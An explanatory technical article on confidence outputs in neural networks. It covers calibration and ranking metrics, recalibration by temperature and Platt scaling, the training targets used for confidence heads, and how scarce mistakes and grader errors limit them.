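# Do separately trained confidence outputs track correctness in neural networks?

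## What a confidence output is and how it is tested

A neural network turns an input into an answer. For example, an image classifier takes a photograph and returns the name of an object, and a language model takes a question and returns text. Some networks also return a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. One of several ways to get this number is to train a separate output to produce it.

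A network of that kind has one trunk and two outputs. The trunk is the stack of layers that converts the input into an internal representation, a long list of numbers. The main output uses this list to produce the answer to the main task, the one the network was built for. The confidence head uses the same list to produce the score. It has its own parameters and its own loss (the quantity that training reduces), and it is trained on examples with known answers, where the main output's answers can be marked right or wrong. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) attached a head with only 2,305 parameters to a language model with two billion. The head has one weight for each of the 2,304 numbers in the model's final hidden state, plus a constant.

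Two other confidence scores do not use a separate confidence head. The softmax response is the probability a classifier gives its top class, used as a confidence score without extra training. Self-assessment is the confidence a user gets by asking a language model about its own answer, either in words or through a true/false question.

For classifiers, the softmax response is the baseline that a trained head has to beat. If a classifier's probabilities equalled the true probabilities of the classes given the input, and all mistakes were equally bad, the top-class probability would be the best possible confidence score and a head could add nothing. Cattelan and Silva (2023) describe this result, known as Chow's rule, in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. Real classifiers do not output the true probabilities, so a head could improve on the softmax response. However, in *A Call to Reflect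 on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that the softmax response performed best overall in a broad comparison on images.

A confidence score gives users a basis for treating some answers differently from others, which the answers alone do not provide. Users can set a threshold, use the answers above it directly, and either discard the rest or send them to a person. A diagnosis system can refer low-scoring scans to a doctor. A car can rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector returns a low score.

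The best threshold depends on the cost of a wrong answer relative to the cost of a human review. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs as much as 20 reviews. Accepting an answer with score $s$ then has an expected cost of $20(1-s)$ reviews, while having a person check it costs one review, so the user should accept the answer when $s$ is above 0.95. This calculation assumes that the score can be treated as the probability that the answer is correct.

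### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between score and frequency: of the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

For a classifier, this condition applies only to the top class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this is weaker but more practical than requiring the same of every class probability. The condition also concerns averages, so a score can satisfy it over all inputs but fail within a subgroup. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that also requires calibration within subgroups.

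Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. Halving a set of calibrated scores leaves their discrimination unchanged but makes them badly calibrated. Conversely, if a network is right 80% of the time, a head that outputs 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check.

### The measures

Let $n$ be the number of answers, $s_i$ the score of answer $i$, and $y_i$ its outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The share of correct answers is $\bar y$.

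The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar scores, takes the gap between the accuracy and the mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Alves and Vermeersch used 10 of equal width, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 with equal numbers of answers in each. Estimates from finite samples can also be strongly biased, so ECE values from different papers can't be compared directly. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) lists several replacements, including estimators with less bias and one that uses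 no bins, but ECE remains the common measure.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better. It responds to calibration and to discrimination at once. A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in a meteorology journal in 1973 pulls them apart:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2 \;=\; \mathrm{REL} - \mathrm{RES} + \mathrm{UNC},$$

$$\mathrm{REL} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2, \quad \mathrm{RES} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\bar y\bigr)^2, \quad \mathrm{UNC} = \bar y(1-\bar y).$$

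REL, the reliability error, measures the same gap as ECE, but squared. RES, the resolution, is large when the score sorts answers into groups whose accuracies are far from the overall accuracy. Resolution ignores direction, so a score that was high on wrong answers and low on correct ones would still have high resolution. UNC, the uncertainty, depends only on how often the main output is right, so no confidence score can change it. The equation is exact if all answers in a bin share one score. Otherwise, it needs small extra terms for the spread within bins.

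AUROC does catch a backwards score. It is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid y_i=1, y_j=0) + \tfrac12 P(s_i = s_j \mid y_i=1, y_j=0).$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have used an equivalent statistic for decades, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) note in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*.

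The remaining measures follow the user's threshold $\tau$ directly. Coverage is the share of answers with a score at or above it, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$c(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf 1[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad r(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf 1[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[s_i \ge \tau]}.$$

Moving the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage. The area under it, $\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$, is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking does not bring the area to zero, because at full coverage the user accepts every mistake.

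### A thousand answers, two scores

A hypothetical network has given 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct. Score A is 0.8 on every answer. Score B is 0.9 on 700 answers, of which 680 are correct, and 0.6 on the other 300, of which 120 are correct.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.107 |
| Reliability error | 0 | 0.016 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.069 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
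| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| AURC (ties in random order) | 0.200 | 0.057 |

The ECE of score B is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in its two groups, weighted by group size. The 0.9 group is 97.1% correct and the 0.6 group is 40% correct, so the ECE is $0.7 \times 0.071 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.11$. The AUROC compares all $800 \times 200 = 160{,}000$ pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in $680 \times 180 = 122{,}400$ pairs, and another 35,200 pairs tie and count as half, so the AUROC is $(122{,}400 + 17{,}600)/160{,}000 = 0.875$. A perfect ranking of these answers would have an AURC of about 0.021.

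Choosing by ECE would favor score A, which is the worse score for deciding which answers to review. No threshold on score A divides the answers, so the user must either accept all 1,000, including the 200 errors, or review them all. With score B, the user can accept 700 answers, 20 of them wrong, and send the other 300, 180 of them wrong, to a reviewer. If each accepted error counts as 20 reviews, the total is 700 reviews with score B, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything and 4,000 for reviewing nothing.

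The example also shows that binning can hide errors that nearly cancel. The mean of score B is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.80, so with a single bin its ECE would be 0.01, even though the low scores are too high and the high scores are too low.

Measured scores behave the same way. Alves and Vermeersch compared their head with the same model's self-assessment on 10,705 graded answers, nearly all to questions about a given passage. Self-assessment had a lower ECE than the head (0.07 against 0.22) but also a lower resolution (0.012 against 0.064). Its ECE was low because its scores clustered near the base rate, which makes them a rough version of score A.

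AUROC also has a weakness, since it ignores how often the main output is right. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a confidence method which alters the classifier also changes the set of mistakes to detect. If the method lowers accuracy by adding errors that are easy to detect, its AUROC can rise. They therefore prefer AURC, which penalises every error the user accepts. Galil and colleagues object that AURC is too sensitive to accuracy, and give a stock market example. One model is 95% accurate with a constant score of 0.95. Another is 40% accurate but scores 0.6 on every correct prediction and 0.4 on every wrong one, so an investor who acts only on the 0.6s never loses. ECE, the Brier score and AURC all rank the constant model higher, while the other model has a perfect AUROC of 1.

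Both complaints are fair, but they apply to different comparisons. When a head is trained on a frozen network, the answers are the same under either score, so AUROC compares only the scores. If training the head also changes the trunk, the answers can change too, and AUROC should be reported with the main task's accuracy. A user who needs a specific accuracy can skip these summary metrics and find the largest coverage that meets the target. At a target of 95%, score B covers 70% of the answers and score A covers none.

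### Repairing the numbers

A user who takes score B's values literally and applies the threshold of 0.95 will accept nothing, because 0.9 and 0.6 are both below it. Score B then loses its advantage over score A. Recalibration corrects this kind of fault by fitting a mapping from old scores to new ones after training.

It became routine after 2017, when Guo and colleagues reported that deep image classifiers were overconfident, meaning that their softmax response was on average well above their accuracy. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. In the 2017 tests, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, whereas an older five-layer network had 4.85%. Their explanation starts with the training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once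 a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. Late in training on CIFAR-100, the network's probabilities for test images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy, even though its error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

Their remedy was temperature scaling. A classifier produces one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The engineer freezes the trained network, runs it on a held-out set of labelled examples and stores the logits. A search then finds the single positive number $T$, the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy on this set when it divides all the logits:

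$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

From then on, the system divides the logits by $T$ before every softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class does not change. On the 110-layer network, dividing by this one number cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and Guo and colleagues found that more elaborate methods rarely did better on images.

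Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain that the search is easy because the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the held-out set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the procedure would push every probability to 0 or 1. This is a risk with small held-out sets, and forbidding temperatures below 1 guards against it. They also discuss why recalibration helps even though training already minimises the same loss. The classical answer is that training can overfit because it adjusts millions of parameters, while recalibration adjusts only one and so hardly can, though they caution that the full picture is more complicated.

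Platt scaling is older, and it suits a confidence head better because it works on a single score. The engineer converts each held-out score to its log-odds, $z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

gives the recorded outcomes, correct or wrong, the highest likelihood. The factor $a$ stretches or compresses the scores around one half, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. For score B the fit is $a \approx 2.19$ and $b \approx -1.30$, which sends 0.9 to 0.971 and 0.6 to 0.4. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.091. The threshold of 0.95 now admits the 700 answers it should. A temperature alone could not have done this, since without the shift $b$ no score above one half can cross to the other side, and the 0.6 group needed to.

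The AUROC of score B is still 0.875 and its AURC still 0.057, because AUROC and the risk–coverage curve depend only on the order of the answers. With $a$ positive, the mapping is strictly increasing, so it preserves that order. In Murphy's terms, recalibration removes the reliability error and leaves the resolution unchanged. Alves and Vermeersch likewise found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of their head from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its AUROC at 0.88. Score A gains nothing from any mapping, because it gives every answer the same value, and the mapped values are therefore also all the same.

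*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the accuracy of the accepted answers with the accuracy a perfect ordering would give at the same coverage. It bounds the shortfall by a sum of terms for label noise, the classifier's limited capacity, ranking errors, the finite sample, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and shifted data. For score B at 70% coverage, the shortfall is 2.9 percentage points. Applying an increasing function to the score does not change the ranking term. To reduce that term, a method must reorder the answers using information that the old score did not contain.

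Temperature scaling can be an exception when a classifier has three or more classes. Galil and colleagues tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that temperature scaling mostly improved the AUROC of the softmax response. This is possible because the new top probability depends on both the old top probability and how the remaining probability was spread over the other classes. For example, if one image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, a temperature of 2 changes their top probabilities to 0.52 and 0.47, which reverses their ranking. The exception does not apply to a head with a single output, because it has no other classes.

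Overconfidence is less general than the 2017 results suggested. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that newer designs, including vision transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several more recent image models are underconfident on ordinary test images, with scores below their accuracy, so the direction of the error evidently has to be measured for each model. Temperature scaling also corrected underconfidence, reducing the ECE of one such model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016.

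Models' self-assessment has also changed. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models in its June 2026 group overstated their accuracy, by as much as 29 percentage points, while in the July group the gap between confidence and accuracy for gpt-5.6-sol was 0.1 points. That model scored 8.5 points on the study's measure of resolution, more than any model in the June group, and the highest score for any model was 12.4. However, the 0.1 is a difference between two averages, the same one-bin comparison that gave score B a misleadingly low 0.01.

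## What the head is trained to predict, and from which mistakes

Recalibration can correct the values of a head's scores but not their order, so the head has to learn the right order during training. How well it does so depends on what it is trained to predict and which answers it is trained on.

To prepare the training data, an engineer runs the main network on examples with known answers and computes a target for each. Researchers have tried at least five kinds of target. Only one, a label marking the answer as correct or wrong, would lead an ideally trained head to output the probability that the answer is correct.

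### A label for correct or wrong

Here the target is the outcome itself, $y=1$ for a correct answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\ell(s,y) = -y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s).$$

The head gives the same output $s$ for all inputs that have the same trunk representation. If the main output is correct for a share $p$ of these inputs, their average loss is $-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$. Its slope, $-\frac{p}{s}+\frac{1-p}{1-s}$, is zero exactly where $s=p$. The best possible output is therefore the probability of a correct answer given the trunk's representation. Squared error has its minimum at the same point, so it would also work.

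Class weights move this minimum. An accurate network makes few mistakes, and engineers often reduce the weight of the correct answers so that they don't swamp the wrong ones. If each correct answer counts $w$ times as much as a wrong one, the average loss becomes $-wp\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{wp}{s}=\frac{1-p}{1-s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

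Suppose the network is right 81% of the time. The weight that balances the two groups is $w=0.19/0.81\approx 0.235$. The head then outputs 0.50 when the true chance is 0.81, and about 0.82 when it is 0.95. A user who set a threshold of 0.95 on these scores would be requiring a true chance of almost 0.99, and would send many good answers to a reviewer.

This distortion is easy to undo. In log-odds, the weight only adds a constant:

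$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log w.$$

The order of the answers is guaranteed to stay the same only if the head can fit $p$ everywhere. In that case, Platt scaling with $a=1$ and $b=-\log w\approx 1.45$ recovers $p$. Alves and Vermeersch trained the head with class weights, then corrected for them with Platt scaling. A small head can't fit $p$ everywhere, so the weights influence which answers it fits well.

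### The probability of the true class

A correctness label of 0 or 1 is the same for a near miss and a gross error. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, replaced this label with the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If a classifier gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.08 to "dog", the target is 0.9 when the picture shows a cat and 0.08 when it shows a dog. The softmax response, which is the classifier's highest probability, would be 0.9 in both cases.

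The ConfidNet head is a small stack of fully connected layers that takes a trained classifier's penultimate-layer activations as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The classifier is frozen, and the head is trained with squared error to match the classifier's true-class probability for each labelled image. In use, the true class is unknown, so the head has to estimate this probability from those activations.

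If the target, the probability the classifier gives the true class, is above one half, no other class can exceed it and the answer is correct. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability and the answer is wrong. Between these values, the answer can be correct or wrong. Corbière and colleagues found that the target values for correct and wrong answers overlapped very little on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They suggest that overconfidence is the reason, since an overconfident classifier seldom gives the true class a middling probability.

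These guarantees hold for the target, which uses the true label, but not for the head's estimate of it. Clean separation in the target is weak evidence that the head's estimates will separate correct answers from wrong ones, because the correct/wrong label separates them perfectly and is still hard to predict.

Squared error is smallest when the output equals the average of the target. Among inputs that look alike to the head, let $\pi_k$ be the share whose true class is $k$, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. The target is $q_k$ in a share $\pi_k$ of the cases, so the best output is

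$$s^*=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,q_k.$$

The chance that the answer is correct is $\pi_{\hat k}$, where $\hat k$ is the class with the highest $q_k$. The head's output equals this chance if the classifier puts all its probability on its answer, which is the most extreme form of overconfidence, but otherwise the two generally differ. If the classifier's probabilities all match the true ones, then $q_k=\pi_k$ and the head outputs $\sum_k\pi_k^2$, which is never more than the chance of being correct and usually less.

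The head can also give a lower output to the answer that is more likely to be correct. If such a classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two classes on one image, its answer is correct half of the time and the head's output is $0.25+0.25=0.50$. If the probabilities on another image are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the answer is correct 55% of the time, but the output is only $0.3025+3\times0.0225=0.37$. No increasing recalibration map can reverse this order.

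### Loss, hints and rejection

Some tasks have no sharp line between correct and wrong. For example, a network that locates a person's joints in a photograph is always off by some distance. Such a network still has a training loss, and in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) trained a small module to predict that loss for each input. They used the predictions to choose which unlabelled images to send to human annotators, assuming that the network would learn most from images with a high loss.

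For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the loss on one image is $-\log q_t$, where $t$ is the true class. This loss contains the same information as ConfidNet's target, on a logarithmic scale. A module trained to predict it with squared error would at best output the expected loss, $-\sum_k\pi_k\log q_k$, which can be any positive number. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, note that the classifier's probabilities already give an estimate of the expected loss, the entropy $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$, which would equal the expected loss if those probabilities were true. As Rabanser and Papernot describe, the correct/wrong label can also be treated as a loss, with a value of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one.

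Squared error failed in Yoo and Kweon's experiments. They trained the module together with the main network, whose losses shrink as it learns, so the module mostly followed the falling scale. (ConfidNet avoids this because its classifier is frozen.) They switched to comparing images in pairs. If image $i$ has the larger real loss $l_i$, the module pays

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\xi-(\hat l_i-\hat l_j)\bigr),$$

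where $\hat l_i$ and $\hat l_j$ are its outputs and the margin $\xi$ is 1. It pays nothing once the outputs are in the right order and at least 1 apart.

This loss trains the head only to rank images. Adding 100 to every output does not change its value, and the distances between outputs do not measure probability. For a single pair in which image $i$ has the larger loss with a chance above one half, the best difference between the two outputs is exactly $\xi$, whether that chance is 51% or 99%.

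The module ranked losses most accurately in classification, where it put about 91% of pairs of CIFAR-10 test images in the right order, compared with about 75% of pairs for locating joints and 70% for detecting objects. For joints, its output had a correlation of 0.68 with the real loss, while the correlation for an entropy computed from the network's own output was 0.45. In classification, choosing images by predicted loss led to a final accuracy of 91.0%, and choosing them by entropy led to 90.6%. The module's advantage over entropy was larger on joints, where the main output does not include class probabilities.

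A network can also learn confidence without an explicit target. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, compare their method to an exam in which students can buy hints. The confidence output $c$ sets how much of the correct answer the network receives during training. The system replaces the class probabilities with a mixture,

$$q'=c\,q+(1-c)\,y,$$

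where $y$ now stands for the correct answer written as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The loss is then the usual cross-entropy on the mixture plus a charge for the hint:

$$-\log q'_t-\lambda\log c.$$

At $c=1$, the network gets no hint and no penalty. As $c$ approaches 0, the hint approaches the full answer and the penalty grows without limit.

The best value of $c$ is simplest to derive for a classifier that puts nearly all its probability on its answer. If the answer is correct, the hint adds nothing. If it is wrong, the true class has a probability near 0 in $q$ and $1-c$ in the mixture. With a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected loss is $-(1-p)\log(1-c)-\lambda\log c$, and its minimum is at

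$$c=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1-p}.$$

This score rises with $p$, so it ranks answers in the right order, but its value also depends on $\lambda$. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct scores 0.50 when $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.91 when $\lambda=1$.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ also changes during training. DeVries and Taylor observed that $c$ often drifted to 1 for every input. Judging by the formula, this is probably because $1-p$ shrinks towards zero on the training set as the network learns it, so a hint eventually reduces the loss by less than its penalty adds. They therefore set a budget $\beta$ for the average of $-\log c$, raising $\lambda$ when the average is above $\beta$ and lowering it when it is below. At their setting of $\beta=0.3$, the training scores tend to a geometric mean of $e^{-0.3}\approx0.74$, whether the network is right 80% or 99% of the time. They report that budgets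 between 0.1 and 1.0 worked about equally well for detecting unfamiliar images. The corresponding means run from 0.90 down to 0.37, a range that would be unacceptable if $c$ were read as a probability but matters little when $c$ is only used to rank inputs.

Finally, a head can learn the decision to accept or reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, start from the coverage the user wants, $c_0$, and train the classifier and a selection output $g$ together. With $\ell_i$ for the main loss on example $i$, $g_i$ for its selection output and $\bar g$ for the average of these outputs, the loss is

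$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i}+\lambda\,\max(0,\;c_0-\bar g)^2.$$

The fraction is the average loss among accepted examples, and the other term penalises accepting too few examples. An additional output is trained on the main task using all examples, because otherwise the trunk would concentrate on part of the training set before it had learned useful features.

Write $R$ for the fraction. Raising $g_i$ lowers the total whenever

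$$\ell_i< R+2\lambda\,\bar g\,\max(0,\;c_0-\bar g).$$

The right-hand side is the same for all examples, so the best solution accepts every input whose expected loss is below a single cut-off and rejects the rest. An answer that is almost certainly correct gets the same score of 1 as an answer whose expected loss is just below the cut-off. Changing the coverage requires retraining.

SelectiveNet accepts an answer when $g$ exceeds 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the share of images accepted this way (the coverage) differed from the requested share by 3.6 percentage points on average. For example, a network trained to accept 75% of images accepted 80% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by resetting the threshold so that $g$ exceeds it on the desired share of a separate set of images. These images need no labels, because coverage does not depend on which answers are correct. By their bound,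 using 5,000 of these images keeps the true coverage within about 1.9 points of the target with 95% probability.

After this correction, SelectiveNet made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than the softmax response at each coverage tested below 100%. At 90% coverage, SelectiveNet got 2.43% of accepted answers wrong, compared with 2.89% for the softmax response. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%.

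The table compares the five targets on a group of images that look alike to the network. Of these images, 70% show cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. The classifier gives the three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so it answers "cat" and is right 70% of the time. The table gives the best output for each target if the classifier stays fixed.

| Target | Best output | Value here |
|---|---|---|
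| Correct or wrong | chance of being correct | 0.70 |
| Correct or wrong, with $w=0.235$ | $wp/(wp+1-p)$ | 0.35 |
| True-class probability | $\sum_k\pi_kq_k$ | 0.65 |
| Loss, squared error | $-\sum_k\pi_k\log q_k$ | 0.97 |
| Loss, in pairs | an order only | any number |
| Hints, $\lambda=0.1$ | depends on $\lambda$ | 0.23 |
| Hints, $\lambda=1$ | depends on $\lambda$ | 0.80 |
| Accept or reject | one side of a cut-off | 0 or 1 |

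The entropy, which is the classifier's estimate of its own loss, is 0.38 here. This is below the true loss of 0.97 because the classifier is overconfident about cats.

### What ConfidNet gained

Corbière and colleagues judged their head mainly by the area under the precision–recall curve for mistakes. If a user flags every answer with a score below some threshold, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A useless score has an area about equal to the error rate, so the areas are comparable within a dataset but not between datasets.

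The table shows their averages over five runs. MNIST and SVHN are sets of digit images. The areas are percentages.

| Dataset and classifier | Softmax response, area | ConfidNet, training set, area | ConfidNet, validation set, area | Softmax response, AUROC | ConfidNet, training set, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.3 | 59.7 | 38.2 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.1 | 45.5 | 31.9 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
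| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.2 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 0.859 | 0.872 |

ConfidNet, trained on the classifier's own training set, beat the softmax response on all five. The gains in AUROC are small, at most 0.013. The gains in area are larger because the area depends mostly on the lowest-scoring answers, where the mistakes are. These figures include a second training stage, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the trunk for the head. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier 100 times with random units switched off and averages the results, did better than ConfidNet in a few comparisons. On CIFAR-100, for example, its AURC was 0.101, compared with 0.108 for ConfidNet and 0.113 for the softmax response. A later, broader comparison by Jaeger and colleagues favoured the softmax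 response overall.

Corbière and colleagues also trained the head on correct/wrong labels, using either cross-entropy, a focal loss (which gives less weight to examples that the head already scores well) or a ranking loss. On CIFAR-10, the area was 49.9 with the true-class probability as the target, 48.0 with cross-entropy, 47.8 with the focal loss and 44.0 with the ranking loss. The order was the same on SVHN, but the true-class probability beat cross-entropy by only 0.7 points. They suggest that a graded target gives the head more to learn from when mistakes are rare. A correct answer with a true-class probability of 0.55 has a target of 0.55, which marks it as doubtful, while a correct/wrong label gives it the same target of 1 as every other correct answer.

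That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The comparison changes the target and the loss function together, so it cannot separate their effects. The area of 49.9 is also 3.8 points below ConfidNet's main result on the same dataset, so ConfidNet's score varied more between experiments than it differed from cross-entropy's. The two are almost equal in AUROC. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), reports 0.921 for the true-class probability and 0.919 for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. An engineer who needs probabilities can therefore train on the correct/wrong label with little loss in performance.

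The thesis also tests ConfidNet's calibration. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 22.4% for the softmax response, 15.6% for ConfidNet and 5.2% for the softmax response after temperature scaling. On the digit images, where the softmax response was already well calibrated, ConfidNet was slightly worse, for example 1.1% compared with 0.5% on SVHN. ConfidNet's calibration error comes partly from its target, whose average does not equal the accuracy, and probably also from the images on which the head was trained.

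### Too few mistakes

In these experiments, the classifier was right on 95.6% of its CIFAR-100 training images but only 66.0% of the held-out validation images. If a head learns correct/wrong labels from the training images well, its scores on those images will average 0.956. If it gives similar scores on new images, they will be about 30 percentage points too high on average. Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests show the same effect in the softmax response on CIFAR-10. A threshold that accepted 75% of the training images accepted only 64% of the test images, because the classifier gives higher probabilities on images it has trained on.

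Recalibration on a few held-out examples can correct the head's average confidence, but it cannot replace the mistakes the head needed to learn which answers are doubtful. In DeVries and Taylor's experiments, large networks often learned to classify every training image correctly, and the confidence output then began to give low scores to easy images. Their hint budget may explain this, because it requires the network to keep using hints even when it no longer needs any. To counter the problem, they made the training images harder with random crops, flips and masks, so that the network continued to make mistakes.

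One reason to train the head on held-out data is that mistakes on new images are the kind it has to detect in use. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the 10% of images that they had set aside for validation. As the table shows, the area fell from 59.7 to 38.2 on MNIST with the one-hidden-layer network. On both MNIST networks and on SVHN, the head trained this way was worse than the softmax response, which needs no training. On CIFAR-100 the area rose from 73.6 to 73.8, well within the variation between runs. The figures in the thesis differ slightly but show the same pattern.

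The number of mistakes explains much of this. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the validation set has 6,000. The classifier's accuracy is above 97%, so it gets fewer than 180 of them wrong, and a head can't learn much from so few. On CIFAR-100, the classifier makes about 1,700 mistakes on the 5,000 validation images. It makes about 2,000 on the other 45,000, because it has learned most of them. The head therefore had a similar number of mistakes to learn from in either case, and it performed about equally well.

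A larger held-out set would contain more mistakes, but it would leave fewer examples for training on the main task. Corbière and colleagues chose not to use one because it would have weakened the classifier.

Cross-fitting avoids this trade-off but takes more computing. The engineer divides the labelled data into, for example, five parts and trains five copies of the network, each on four of the parts. Each copy then answers the examples in the part it did not train on, and the engineer trains the head on the answers from all five copies. The deployed network trains on all the data. On CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, copies with an accuracy of 66% would make 17,000 mistakes, ten times as many as on the validation set.

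The method has two weaknesses. Each copy has seen less data than the final network and probably makes more mistakes, so the head's scores will tend to be too low. A small recalibration set can correct most of this. The more serious weakness is that the hidden units of separately trained networks do not correspond. Unit 12 may respond to fur in one copy and to wheels in another, so a head that learned from the copies' representations would not work on the final network.

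One solution is to give the head inputs that mean the same thing in every copy, such as the sorted class probabilities or the text of the answer. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) presents a predictor of this kind for language models. It estimates confidence from the input and the generated text alone. Another solution is to share a frozen trunk that has not trained on the examples and refit only the output layers.

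These techniques are often unnecessary for language models, because an engineer who attaches a head to a trained model can ask the model new questions and collect as many mistakes as the budget allows. The hard part is then deciding which answers are mistakes.

### Errors in the grading

A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but a language model may word a correct answer differently from the reference. If it answers "the Dutch capital" where the reference answer is "Amsterdam", a program that compares strings will mark it wrong. Another language model can handle paraphrases better as the grader, but it also makes mistakes. The head learns from the grader's marks, so at best it predicts the chance that the grader will mark an answer correct.

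Suppose the grader marks a share $u$ of correct answers as wrong and a share $v$ of wrong answers as correct. An answer with a true chance $p$ of being correct then gets a correct mark with probability

$$s=(1-u)\,p+v\,(1-p)=v+(1-u-v)\,p.$$

With $u=0.10$ and $v=0.02$, a true probability of 0.95 becomes a score of 0.86, and even a certain answer scores only 0.90, so a threshold of 0.95 would accept nothing. The order of the scores is unchanged as long as $u+v$ is below 1, and an engineer who knows both rates can recover $p=(s-v)/(1-u-v)$.

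Grading errors also distort the tests. Suppose this grader marks 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. It marks 80 of the correct answers as wrong and 4 of the 200 wrong answers as correct. A perfect confidence score, 1 for every truly correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, would have a measured AUROC of only 0.85. A head that has learned the grader's marks perfectly would have a measured ECE of zero, even though its scores differ from the true chances of being correct. Recalibrating on marks from the same grader would not reveal the difference.

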